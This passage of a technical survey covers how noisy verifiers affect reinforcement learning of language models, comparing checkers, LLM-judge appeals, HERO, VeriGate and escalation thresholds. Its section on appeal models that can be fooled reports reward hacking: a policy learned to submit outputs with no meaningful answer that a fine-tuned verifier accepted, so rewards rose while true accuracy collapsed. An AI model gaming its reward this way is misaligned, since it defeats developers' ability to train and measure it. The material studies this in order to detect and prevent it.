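| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at zero is clear. The claim about the endpoint has less support, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind the clean one.

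Other experiments with random flips don't all match the theory. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when 40% of questions had their rewards flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. That is a small loss for a J of 0.2. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, and a J of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

The effect of errors also depends on how they are distributed within a group of rollouts. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short programming problems and compared two kinds of noise with the same J of 0.8. When they flipped the rewards of whole groups at random, the model's final score was 0.883, compared with 0.884 with clean rewards. When they flipped individual rollouts instead, it was 0.863. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage but keeps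 their relative sizes, whereas flipping a single rollout also distorts the comparison between rollouts. The 0.863 score comes from only two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Whether more compute closes the gap

If noise only slows learning, a developer could accept a cheaper overseer and pay for more training. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and flipped rewards at random. They varied the false positive and false negative rates from 0% to 50% and used 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per prompt.

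More rollouts raised accuracy at every noise level, but the gap between clean and noisy training remained. In the formula that Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted to the larger model's results, going from 8 to 32 rollouts adds 6.9 percentage points at every noise level, so the formula can't show whether the gap narrows. Any conclusion about the gap has to rest on the individual results, with one run per setting.

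Results in an appendix are more favourable to extra compute. The larger model did better with 30% of all rewards flipped and 64 rollouts per prompt than with clean rewards and 4 rollouts. Extra compute can therefore make up for a noisy overseer, but here it took 16 times as many rollouts, and in most cases cleaner rewards would have helped at 64 rollouts too.

These results conflict with Rad and colleagues' less than they appear to. Rad and colleagues' theory is about training for more steps, whereas Mitsuhashi and colleagues mainly made each step's estimate more precise. Mitsuhashi and colleagues saw rewards level off well before the end of their preliminary runs, so more steps might not have helped either. But they also used a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the model it started from. Rad and colleagues left the penalty out of their experiments, and their equations predict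 a lasting gap when it is present. The policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J moves that point closer to the starting model. A developer who uses a KL penalty should therefore expect a worse overseer to slow training and lower the final accuracy.

### Which error costs more

J gives equal weight to a percentage point of false positives and a percentage point of false negatives, but false positives did more damage in the experiments by Rad and colleagues. At a J of 0.3, the policy solved 14.6% of problems when all the errors were false positives and 16.0% when all were false negatives. Mitsuhashi and colleagues, however, concluded that false negatives are worse.

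Both could be right, because the learning equation contains σ(p) as well as J, and σ(p) depends on how often the policy is correct. Gupta and Joshi also note that scaling by J is exact only if the program subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Dividing the speed in the equation by the speed with a perfect overseer gives $J\sqrt{p(1-p)}/\sigma(p)$. The next table applies this ratio to the five rules, assuming that their error rates are the same on easy and hard prompts.

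| Rule | J | Speed if 10% of rollouts are correct | 50% correct | 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker wins | 0.856 | 90% | 86% | 61% |
| Judge wins | 0.803 | 63% | 80% | 63% |
| Either accepts | 0.886 | 68% | 89% | 88% |
| Both accept | 0.774 | 87% | 79% | 50% |
| Stronger judge decides | 0.972 | 97% | 97% | 89% |

On hard prompts, "checker wins" is much faster than "either accepts", despite its lower J. If the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time, "either accepts" accepts about 10 correct rollouts and 9 wrong ones out of 100, so nearly half of the accepted rollouts are wrong. The checker alone accepts about 9 correct ones and almost no wrong ones. By contrast, on an easy prompt with 90 correct rollouts out of 100, the checker rejects about 13 correct ones and 10 wrong ones, so most of the rollouts it penalizes are correct. When J is the same, the equation implies that false positives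 do more harm than false negatives if fewer than half of the rollouts are correct, and less harm if more than half are.

The experiments fit this pattern. The policy that Rad and colleagues trained started at 12.8% correct, well inside the range where false positives should do more harm. In the formulas that Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reaches about 61% accuracy with clean rewards and 8 rollouts, and a 50% false-negative rate alone harms it more than a 50% false-positive rate alone. The smaller model reaches only about 40%, and the false positives harm it more, although the paper presents it as a general finding that false negatives do more harm. The differences are only a few points, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

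The fit for the larger model also casts doubt on any strong claim about asymmetry. With $a$ as the false-negative rate and $b$ as the false-positive rate, the part that depends on noise is

$$-1.052a^2 - 1.978ab - 0.936b^2 + 0.577a + 0.565b$$

The coefficients for $a$ and $b$ are so similar that the formula is close to a function of $a + b$, which equals 1 − J. The formula also predicts that false positives alone, at a rate of 30%, would raise accuracy 8.5 points above clean training. Mitsuhashi and colleagues warn against relying on this predicted optimum. A quadratic curve fitted to results that stay flat and then drop sharply tends to bulge upwards like this.

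The study by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye can't settle whether precision should come first. In their test of unequal error rates, one random draw decided whether to flip all the correct rollouts in a group, and a separate draw decided whether to flip all the wrong ones. If neither flip happens, the advantages are right. If both happen, every advantage reverses, and if only one happens, all the rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal. The average signal is $(1-a)(1-b) - ab = 1 - a - b = J$ times the clean one, where $a$ and $b$ are the two flip probabilities, so swapping them doesn't change it. Gupta and Joshi cite the study for advice to put precision first, but Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye say their experiments don't establish such a preference.

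They also trained the model with two language-model judges in place of the unit tests. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but the best score was 0.871 with the 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with the 4-billion-parameter one, whose acceptances were less often correct. High recall was therefore not enough to ensure a high score. Because each judge graded a different policy's output, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from false positives.

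### When the highest J is the wrong target

The choice between "checker wins" and "either accepts" depends on how much harm each type of error does. Switching to "either accepts" raises the true-positive rate by 12.6 points and the false-positive rate by 9.6 points, so it is the better rule only if a point of false positives does less than 1.3 times as much harm as a point of false negatives. In the experiments by Rad and colleagues, a 70% false-positive rate lowered the final score by 6.2 points and a 70% false-negative rate lowered it by 4.8, which is also a ratio of 1.3. On this crude measure the two rules tie, and the 0.03 advantage of "either accepts" in J is little reason to prefer it.

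According to *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, maximizing J also implicitly sets a cost ratio between false positives and false negatives, which depends on how common the condition is. Here the condition is that a rollout is correct. When half of the rollouts are correct, one false positive counts as much as one false negative. When 80% are correct, one false positive counts as much as four false negatives. A developer who cares about the number of wrong rollouts in the training data should choose a cost ratio explicitly and recalculate the best rule as the policy improves.

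The strongest reason to give false positives extra weight is that a policy can learn to produce them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) found that consistent false positives could stop or reverse learning even when they were rare at the start, so a J measured before training didn't predict the outcome. Not all false positives have this effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) places the weak MBPP test suites well inside the region where J is positive. Gupta and Joshi report that these suites inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged. If the audit finds false positives with an obvious common cause, "checker wins" is safer than you would expect from its J, provided the checker doesn't share the fault.

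### Different rules for different tasks

A single precedence rule for all tasks would ignore whether each checker tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. Appeals suit mathematical answer checkers, which mostly err by rejecting correct answers. The case for appeals is even stronger on general-science questions, where Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers recognize only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

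When the tests for a programming task are incomplete, their rejections are more reliable than their acceptances. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this for several kinds of check, using answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. A program that fails a valid test is wrong, so they count every rejection by the tests as correct. The share of acceptances that were wrong was 20.7% on CodeContests, 24.0% on LiveCodeBench and 64.5% on TACO, three sets of programming problems. The TACO tests still caught 87.9% of wrong programs, which gives them a J of 0.879, higher than that of the checker in the running example. Most of their acceptances were wrong because only about 6% of the TACO programs were correct.

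Replacing the checker in the running example with the LiveCodeBench tests changes the ranking of the rules. These tests accept every correct program and 10.8% of wrong ones. If the judge keeps its error rates and its errors are independent of the tests' errors, the results are:

| Rule | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests win | 100% | 10.8% | 0.892 |
| Either accepts | 100% | 19.4% | 0.806 |
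| Both accept | 90% | 1.0% | 0.890 |

An appeal against a failed test can only add false positives, because the tests reject no correct programs. Asking the judge to confirm each pass leaves J almost unchanged, but removes nine-tenths of the false positives along with a tenth of the correct programs. That is worthwhile if the policy might learn to exploit gaps in the tests. These conclusions depend on the tests being valid, which is doubtful for tests written by a language model, since most of those in Rajan's audit rejected the reference solution.

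A judge can also be more reliable when it objects than when it approves. Xu and colleagues asked the Qwen model to look for errors in its own answers to olympiad mathematics problems. When it reported an error, it was right 95.8% of the time, but it caught only 12.5% of the wrong answers, which implies a J of about 0.12. Such a judge's objections deserve weight, but its approvals are nearly useless for confirming answers. A rule that always favours the checker would ignore this difference.

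Xu and colleagues built a training method on the same principle. It makes rejected rollouts less likely, more strongly when the overseer accepted more of the group, and never directly rewards an accepted rollout. It did better than GRPO in nine of ten comparisons, which covered five sets of problems and two model sizes. The average share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 48.9% to 52.9% for the smaller model and from 48.3% to 52.1% for the larger one. Varied answers help on this measure, so the gain may not carry over to a policy that gets only one attempt.

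Setting precedence by task type also makes the audit more work, because each type needs its own agreement table. At 200 checks per cell, that is 800 checks per type. A developer can reduce this work by pooling tasks that use the same checking code and have similar answer formats, but shouldn't pool mathematics with programming, because a combined table would average two checkers that err in opposite directions.

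## When a pass-or-fail checker conflicts with a model's opinion

The most common dispute is between a checker and a model that evaluates the same rollout more flexibly. The options depend on what the model returns. A judge's verdict can contradict the checker's, so the escalation rule has to specify which one to use. A reward model's score doesn't by itself contradict the checker, since a rollout can fail the check and still score higher than other failures. In that case, the developer has to decide how much to let the score change the reward.

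### Appeals in practice

On appeal, the judge in the running example overturns 1,112 of the checker's 5,680 rejections. Only 630 of the rollouts in those 1,112 cases are correct, so 43% of the successful appeals reward a wrong answer. For real appeals, that percentage depends on the appeal model and on how many of the checker's rejections were mistakes.

Huang and colleagues tested appeals on a fixed set of answers before using them in training. Their checker was math-verify, and their appeal model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step. In this test, the appeal model saw only the reference answer and the answer extracted from the rollout, and decided whether they were equivalent. GPT-4o supplied the true labels. The next table gives precision and recall on four sets of mathematics problems, and its last two columns convert them into counts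 per 1,000 correct answers.

| Problems | Checker alone (precision / recall) | With appeals (precision / recall) | Correct answers recovered | Extra wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 99.9% / 95.1% | 99.2% / 97.6% | 25 | 7 |
| ORZ-Math | 99.7% / 95.3% | 98.9% / 97.9% | 26 | 8 |
| DeepScaleR | 99.5% / 93.5% | 98.6% / 96.8% | 33 | 9 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 98.8% / 87.7% | 95.4% / 90.3% | 26 | 33 |

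On the first three sets, the appeals recover about three or four correct answers for each wrong one they let in. On Skywork-OR1, where the checker misses the most correct answers, the appeals let in more wrong answers than they recover correct ones. The small model seems to struggle with the same answers that the checker can't parse.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the DeepScaleR problems, with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with the checker alone and to 57.3 with appeals. The 2.3-point gain from appeals required the 25.7% of extra training time mentioned earlier, and more training with the checker alone did not make up the difference. The gain was uneven, with scores on the AIME 2024 competition problems rising from 15.3 to 20.4 while two of the other benchmarks moved by half a point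 or less. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of its run, so a difference of a point or so could be luck.

The result also held with other data and a stronger appeal model trained for verification. On Skywork-OR1, appeals raised the average score from 58.7 to 60.6. On general-science questions, where the checker recognized only 47% of correct answers, appeals raised the score on a graduate-level science test from 41.4 to 45.0.

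### A faster appeal model

Appeals can recover more correct responses when the checker makes more mistakes. The audit mentioned earlier, in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers generated four responses to each of about 250,000 mathematics problems, then had two language models review the responses that Prime Verifier, a common checker, had rejected. A rejection counted as a mistake only if both models considered the response correct, so 38.5% is probably an undercount. The researchers read 200 of the supposed mistakes and agreed with the models on 199. Most of the mistakes involved ordinary words in the answer or the reference, and differences in formatting and notation were the next most common cause.

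In the running example, 12% of the checker's rejections are mistakes, and the judge is right 57% of the time when it overturns a verdict. If 38.5% of the rejections were mistakes, the same judge would be right 85% of the time. A developer can therefore get a good idea of whether appeals are worthwhile by auditing a sample of rejections before choosing an appeal model.

Wrongly rejecting answers also removes training signal. Xu and colleagues trained on 5,000 hard problems, with eight rollouts per prompt. Early in the run, the checker rejected all eight rollouts on about 50% of prompts, while the two language models found no correct rollout on only 35%. Nearly a third of the groups the checker rejected entirely therefore contained a correct answer, and the policy learned nothing from them.

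The appeal model, TinyV, is another 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 159,000 examples labeled by larger language models, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones. The checker had actually rejected some of these answers, and others were artificial variations on reference answers. TinyV reads the question, the reference and the extracted answer, and returns only "True" or "False". Using it added 6% to the time per training step. A version that wrote an analysis before its verdict produced similar policies, but training took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7. Written reasoning probably also explains much of the higher overhead in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, whose appeal model was the same size.

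With TinyV, average scores on four benchmarks rose from 51.8 to 54.5 for one policy and from 57.2 to 60.0 for another. Most of that gain comes from HardVerify-Math, where scores rose by 10.0 and 6.4 points. Xu and colleagues built this benchmark from 250 questions on which Prime Verifier had rejected a correct answer. On the other three benchmarks, the average gains are 0.2 and 1.6 points. These may be too low, because Prime Verifier graded those three and would miss any improvement that came from correct answers it rejects. But the training problems also came from questions with known false negatives, so a developer with ordinary data should expect smaller gains than the four-benchmark averages.

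Training only on questions with simple answers avoids the conflict, but it gives the policy less practice on the kind of question that causes disputes. Xu and colleagues trained on 5,000 DeepScaleR problems with simple answers, using the checker alone, and the first policy scored 53.0 on HardVerify-Math. It scored 58.6 when trained on the hard-to-check problems with the same checker, and 68.7 with TinyV.

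A policy can also recover some of the lost reward without an appeal. Gupta and Joshi cite a policy that learned to put its final answer in the format that math-verify recognizes. Appeals probably help most when the answer has no standard format, for example when it contains words.

### Appeal models that the policy can fool

Every mistake that an appeal adds is a false positive. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows the danger of false positives in an artificial task where a program can calculate each rollout's exact reward. In every replication, policies trained on a verifier that erred towards acceptance earned less true reward than policies trained on the exact reward, and the difference was significant in most replications. A second lenient verifier, with a different design, lowered the true reward even further.

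Huang and colleagues ran into this problem when trying to improve their appeal model. They had it judge a collection of answers several times, kept about 20,000 judgments that matched GPT-4o's, and fine-tuned the model on them. On answers the checker had rejected, its average precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. Anyone choosing between the two versions on these figures would have picked the fine-tuned one.

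The fine-tuned model seemed fine for about 450 iterations of training, and then the rewards suddenly shot up. To check whether the policy had improved, the researchers had GPT-4o grade its answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. These grades, which they call the oracle reward, did not jump with the rewards and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit outputs with no meaningful answer, which the fine-tuned model accepted. Benchmark scores collapsed too. Even the best checkpoint from before the collapse averaged only 55.6, compared with 55.0 for the checker alone and 57.3 for the original appeal model.

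The same thing happened after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1, and after about 200 on the science questions, where the final result (35.9) was slightly below the untrained policy's (36.4). A trial run of 100 steps would have missed all three failures. The appeal model did not change during these runs, so auditing it again on the original answers would also have missed them. Grading the policy's current outputs with a different model exposed the problem.

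A classifier-style verifier was much more reliable. Huang and colleagues used xVerify-3B, which returns a verdict without writing any reasoning, for appeals in the same DeepScaleR set-up. Its rewards never differed from the oracle's by more than 0.004, and the gap did not grow. By the end of the run, the policy scored 21.7 on AIME 2024, at least as high as with any other verifier they had tried in that set-up.

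The researchers suggest two reasons. Misleading text in the input can cause a model that reasons before it decides to make a mistake partway through, whereas a classifier writes no intermediate reasoning. Training a model only to separate right answers from wrong ones may also teach it to ignore irrelevant features. The comparison doesn't isolate either cause, because xVerify-3B had different training data and twice as many parameters as the fine-tuned model. Size probably doesn't explain the difference, though. When Huang and colleagues tested verifiers on 13 types of deliberately misleading answer, a half-billion-parameter version of xVerify accepted almost none of them. Some much larger models that wrote out their reasoning did worse, and a 72-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics accepted 12% on average.

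The original appeal model caused no trouble in training, but it accepted more than a fifth of the answers in several of these tests. Huang and colleagues think their policy was too weak to discover the flaw. If so, a trouble-free run with one policy is poor evidence that the same appeal model will be safe with a stronger policy.

Ordinary accuracy was also a weak guide to how much a policy would learn. On DeepScaleR rejections, the verifier used in the Skywork-OR1 and science runs had 90% precision and 80% recall, compared with 70% and 50% for the original appeal model, yet it gave a slightly lower training result on that dataset, 57.0. Gupta and Joshi report another case in which a much more accurate verifier improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. They also note that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported. Like xVerify, TinyV returns only a verdict, which may protect it from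 misleading answers, but developers should test this before relying on it.

### Keeping graded scores within the checker's verdicts

*Hybrid Reinforcement* suggests that a reward model works badly for appeals when a developer uses a threshold to turn its score into a pass-or-fail verdict. The paper tested AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, on 750 answers to problems that are hard to check. At the lowest of four thresholds, the model accepted 91.7% of correct answers and 46.4% of wrong ones. At the highest, it accepted 62.4% of correct answers and 18.1% of wrong ones. Its J peaked at 0.51, compared with 0.68 for the best checker in the same test. A threshold also discards the differences between scores on the same side of it.

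An alternative is to take a weighted average of the two signals. Let $c_i$ be 1 if rollout $i$ passes the check and 0 if it fails, and let $s_i$ be its reward-model score. The reward is then $w c_i + (1-w)s_i$, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. A failed rollout gets a higher reward than one that passed if its score is higher by more than $w/(1-w)$. This threshold is 1 for a weight of 0.5 and only 9 for a weight of 0.9. AceMath's average score rose from below 5 to above 30 in one training run, so if a developer blends raw scores, no ordinary weight guarantees that a rollout that passes will get a higher reward than one that fails.

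HERO, the method proposed in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, prevents such reversals. For each prompt, the program separates the rollouts that passed from those that failed. Within each set, it rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$u_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon}$$

It then fits the rescaled scores into a narrow band around the checker's verdict:

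$$r_i = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u_i & \text{if the rollout failed} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta u_i & \text{if it passed} \end{cases}$$

When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.05, failures score between −0.05 and 0.05 and passes score between 0.95 and 1.05. Every failure therefore ranks below every pass, however high the failure's original score was.

The earlier group of four rollouts shows how this affects training. A and D are correct. Suppose the reward model gives A, B, C and D scores of 9, 2, −1 and 7. The table covers the case where the checker wrongly rejects only D and the case where it rejects all four.

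| Rollout | Truth | Score | Reward, only A passes | Advantage | Reward, none pass | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 9 | 0.950 | +1.73 | 0.050 | +1.20 |
| B | wrong | 2 | −0.013 | −0.60 | −0.020 | −0.57 |
| C | wrong | −1 | −0.050 | −0.69 | −0.050 | −1.33 |
| D | correct | 7 | 0.050 | −0.44 | 0.030 | +0.69 |

In the first case, D's advantage is −0.44 instead of the −0.58 the checker alone would give. HERO reduces the penalty for a false rejection but still pushes the policy away from a correct answer. A successful appeal would have raised D's advantage to +1.

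In the second case, the checker alone would give no training signal, but HERO gives a strong one. The rewards differ by no more than 0.1, but GRPO divides them by their standard deviation, which is just as small, so the advantages are full-sized. The narrow band limits the reward model's influence only when the checker's verdicts are mixed. When all the rollouts fail, or all pass, the reward model determines the whole update. Its ranking is good in this case, but if B had the highest score, the policy would learn a wrong answer from a full-sized update.

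Training with a reward model alone can make a policy much worse. When AceMath's score was the only reward on hard-to-check problems, the policy's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost zero by step 150, while the reward kept rising. Training with the same reward model was stable on problems that the checker could handle.

### What HERO gained

The experimenters first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own correct solutions, then trained it on 2,000 problems. Some runs used problems with easy-to-check answers, some used hard-to-check ones, and some used a mixture. The table lists average scores on four benchmarks with easy-to-check answers, then on two with hard-to-check answers, which GPT-4o graded.

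| Training problems | Reward model alone | Checker alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixture | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO did best in all six comparisons, but its largest gain on hard-to-check benchmarks came from training on easy-to-check problems. This makes sense if HERO needs a reliable checker to anchor the scores. With hard-to-check training problems, the checker rejected most rollouts, and HERO beat the reward model alone by less than three points. The "hard-to-check" label is uncertain because the experimenters chose problems on which a generated solution had failed the check, and some of those solutions may have been wrong.

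When trained on easy-to-check problems, an 8-billion-parameter model from another family also did better with HERO than with the checker alone, by 2.5 points on easy-to-check benchmarks and 2.3 points on hard-to-check ones. However, it did worse with HERO on one of the two hard-to-check benchmarks.

Plain blending brought almost no benefit. With checker weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, average scores on the easy-to-check benchmarks were between 55.9 and 58.7, compared with 58.3 for the checker alone and 62.0 for HERO. On HardVerify-Math, they were between 60.2 and 61.4, compared with 61.0 for the checker alone and 73.2 for HERO. *Hybrid Reinforcement* attributes this to unstable training, which it says happens because blended rewards no longer separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The final scores fit that explanation but don't prove it, because they showed little or no improvement but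 didn't collapse.

Graded scores helped more among failures than among passes. The HardVerify-Math result was 68.4 with graded scores only for failures and 65.2 with them only for passes. Failures include correct answers that the checker missed, and groups in which every answer failed would provide no signal without graded scores. Widening the score band lowered results on easy-to-check data, and a reward model ten times larger made little difference.

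HERO also multiplies every reward for a prompt by a weight that increases with the spread of the reward model's scores, to emphasize difficult prompts. Removing this weight lowered the HardVerify-Math result from 73.2 to 69.4. This drop is hard to explain, because under the GRPO formula given earlier, multiplying a whole group's rewards by the same number has no effect. The formula divides by the rewards' standard deviation, which grows by the same factor. The weight can matter only if the program skips that division or applies the weight to the advantages afterwards. A developer who copies the method should check which of these the code does.

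### Scoring the steps when every rollout fails

Agrawal, Liu and Huang give the model a smaller role in *VeriGate* (2026). Their method uses a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution, but only when the checker has rejected every rollout for a prompt. If $A_i$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage of rollout $i$, the advantage for its step $j$ is

$$\tilde{A}_{i,j} = \begin{cases} A_i & \text{if some rollouts pass and others fail} \\[4pt] \dfrac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)} & \text{if every rollout fails} \end{cases}$$

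Here $c_{i,j}$ is a score for the step, and $\bar{c}$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of these scores. In the full method, the score for a step also depends on the steps that follow it.

Suppose two failed rollouts have two steps each, with scores of 0.8 and 0.2 in the first and 0.5 and 0.5 in the second. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.21, so the four advantages are +1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0. The update makes the first rollout's good opening step more likely and its bad second step less likely. HERO would give both steps the same advantage, because it scores whole solutions.

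Gupta and Joshi report that when a process reward model supplied the whole reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's score on school arithmetic problems dropped from 71.1 to 31.2. Restricting the model to groups in which every rollout failed avoided this drop. Under that restriction, the process model loses its influence on a prompt as soon as one rollout passes, but it controls the reward for the whole run on prompts that the policy never solves. Process models can also reward style over logic. In another experiment in the survey, a policy lost 43% of the reward it had gained from a process model when the experimenters rephrased its answers.

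VeriGate calls on the process model more often when prompts are harder. With the running example's checker and eight independent rollouts per prompt, the checker rejects all eight on about 1% of prompts that the policy solves half the time, and on 47% of prompts that it solves 10% of the time. About 12% of the failed groups on those harder prompts would contain a correct rollout that the checker had missed. In the early training that Xu and colleagues measured, the figure was nearly a third. An appeal could recover these answers directly, whereas VeriGate depends on the process model to give their steps high scores. VeriGate does not correct the checker's false rejections in mixed groups.

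### Choosing a design

Each design relies on a different kind of accuracy, so the audit should measure the one that matters.

| Design | Assumption about the checker | Assumption about the model | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | Both verdicts are usually right | None | Correct answers in unfamiliar forms get no reward |
| Appeal | Acceptances are reliable, but many rejections are mistakes | It rarely accepts wrong answers, even after the policy has adapted to it | The policy learns to win appeals with wrong answers |
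| HERO | Both verdicts are usually right, but too coarse | It can rank answers that got the same verdict | The model takes over when all verdicts match |
| VeriGate | Verdicts are right when they are mixed, but uninformative when every rollout fails | It can recognize good steps in failed solutions | The model shapes training on prompts the policy can't solve |

Appeals make sense if the audit finds that the checker rejects many correct answers and the appeal model is usually right when it overturns a rejection. Huang and colleagues advise using a checker alone where its precision and recall are both high, adding appeals where its rules miss too many correct answers, and preferring classifiers to models that write out their reasoning. The evidence on cost also favours classifiers. If the best available appeal model accepts about as many wrong answers as it recovers correct ones, as on Skywork-OR1,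 it is better to repair the checker or find a stronger model first.

If most of the checker's rejections are right, appeals will recover few correct answers, and the remaining problem is prompts on which every rollout fails. VeriGate addresses only those prompts. HERO also changes the rewards in mixed groups and in groups where everything passes, so it needs a reward model that can rank correct answers against each other, as well as wrong ones. The evidence that AceMath can do this is limited. In a batch of training rollouts, its scores separated passes from failures almost at random in 13.7% of groups, and that test treated the checker's verdicts as the truth. The test did not measure how well AceMath ranks answers that got the same verdict, which is what HERO uses it for. An auditor can measure this by having people compare pairs of such answers.

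*Hybrid Reinforcement* also compared HERO with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge that supplied the whole reward. After training on the mixed problems, the two scored almost the same on hard-to-check benchmarks, at 64.1 and 63.3. Neither this comparison nor the others settle whether HERO is better than an appeal, because the judge graded every rollout instead of only the rejected ones. A developer could also combine designs by running appeals first and using VeriGate only on groups that still have no accepted rollout. The process model would then receive fewer groups containing a correct answer that the checker had rejected, but an appeal that accepted a wrong answer would also keep that group from reaching the process model.

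None of these designs helps when the checker accepts wrong answers. Appeals cover only rejections. With the narrower band, HERO gives a reward of at least 0.95 to a wrong program that passes weak unit tests. VeriGate treats the pass as proof that the program is better than the failing programs around it. For tasks with such a checker, the model has to review the passes, as in the earlier rule that accepts a program only if both overseers accept it.

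## Choosing which cases to send to a stronger judge

An appeal sends every rejection to a second overseer, and the fifth rule in the running example sends every disagreement to a stronger judge. Neither rule depends on what a call costs or on whether the stronger judge is likely to do better on that rollout.

### The basic threshold

Suppose a wrong verdict costs $L$, measured in harm to the training run, and a call to the stronger judge costs $k$ in the same units. For a rollout $x$, let $e_1(x)$ be the probability that the current verdict is wrong, and $e_2(x)$ the probability that the stronger judge's verdict would be wrong. Keeping the current verdict has an expected cost of $L e_1(x)$, while escalating has an expected cost of $L e_2(x) + k$. Escalation therefore pays when

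$$e_1(x) - e_2(x) > \frac{k}{L}$$

The next table applies this to the running example. The checker's verdict stands unless the stronger judge overrules it. That judge rejects 5% of correct rollouts and accepts 3% of wrong ones.

| Verdicts | Rollouts | Errors if the checker's verdict stands | Errors after escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 3,872 | 2 | 194 |
| Only the checker accepts | 448 | 18 | 22 |
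| Only the judge accepts | 1,112 | 630 | 46 |
| Neither accepts | 4,568 | 70 | 138 |

Escalation reduces errors only when the judge accepts a rollout that the checker rejected. In those cases, 1,112 calls remove 584 errors. The calls cost about $148, or 25 cents per error removed, at the price Plesner and colleagues recorded for Claude Opus 4.6. When the two overseers agree, they are almost always right, so escalation adds errors.

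Whether to escalate the 448 rollouts that only the checker accepts is a close decision. Escalating them removes about 17 false positives and adds about 21 false negatives. Even ignoring the extra calls, this makes sense only if a false positive does at least 1.2 times as much harm as a false negative, and the experiments by Rad and colleagues suggested a ratio of about 1.3. Not escalating them saves 29% of the calls and keeps J at 0.97.

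$L$ is the hardest quantity to estimate, since nobody knows what one wrong verdict costs a training run in dollars. A developer can avoid the problem by fixing a budget and spending it where each dollar removes the most errors. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) derives the matching condition for cascades, which are chains of models that can each pass a case to a more expensive one. At the optimum, the expected gain in accuracy per unit of cost is the same at every threshold. The same reasoning applies across task types. If one more call on programming tasks would remove more errors than one more on mathematics, the developer should lower the threshold for programming and raise it for mathematics.

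### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

This threshold comes from the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites two papers on it by C. K. Chow, one from 1957 on character recognition and one from 1970 on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Chow's rule gives each refusal a fixed penalty $c$, and the classifier answers only if its chance of being wrong is below $c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case where $c$ is 0.2. With that penalty, an overseer following the rule would accept a rollout whose probability of being correct is above 0.8, reject one below 0.2, and send everything in between to the stronger judge. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the estimates need to be accurate only near the thresholds.

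Chow assumed that the classifier knows the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are far off, and that Fumera and colleagues proposed using a different threshold for each class. An overseer would then use one threshold for acceptances and another for rejections, which makes sense because the two verdicts have different error rates.

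*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out that Chow's rule is the special case where the second decider is always right, or $e_2(x) = 0$ in the inequality above. Real judges make mistakes, which can change which cases are worth escalating. Suppose a weaker judge has a 30% chance of being wrong about an algebra answer and the same chance of being wrong about an essay. If the stronger judge's error rates are 5% on algebra and 30% on essays, escalation reduces the expected error only for the algebra answer, but Chow's rule treats both cases alike.

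Learning to defer trains the escalation rule on the mistakes of both the weaker and the stronger judge. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes an experiment with images from 100 classes, in which a classifier with 79% accuracy could pass images to a simulated expert. The expert was right 94% of the time on one group of classes and guessed on the rest. When the first group contained between 30 and 90 classes, the learned rule was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than a baseline that used confidence scores.

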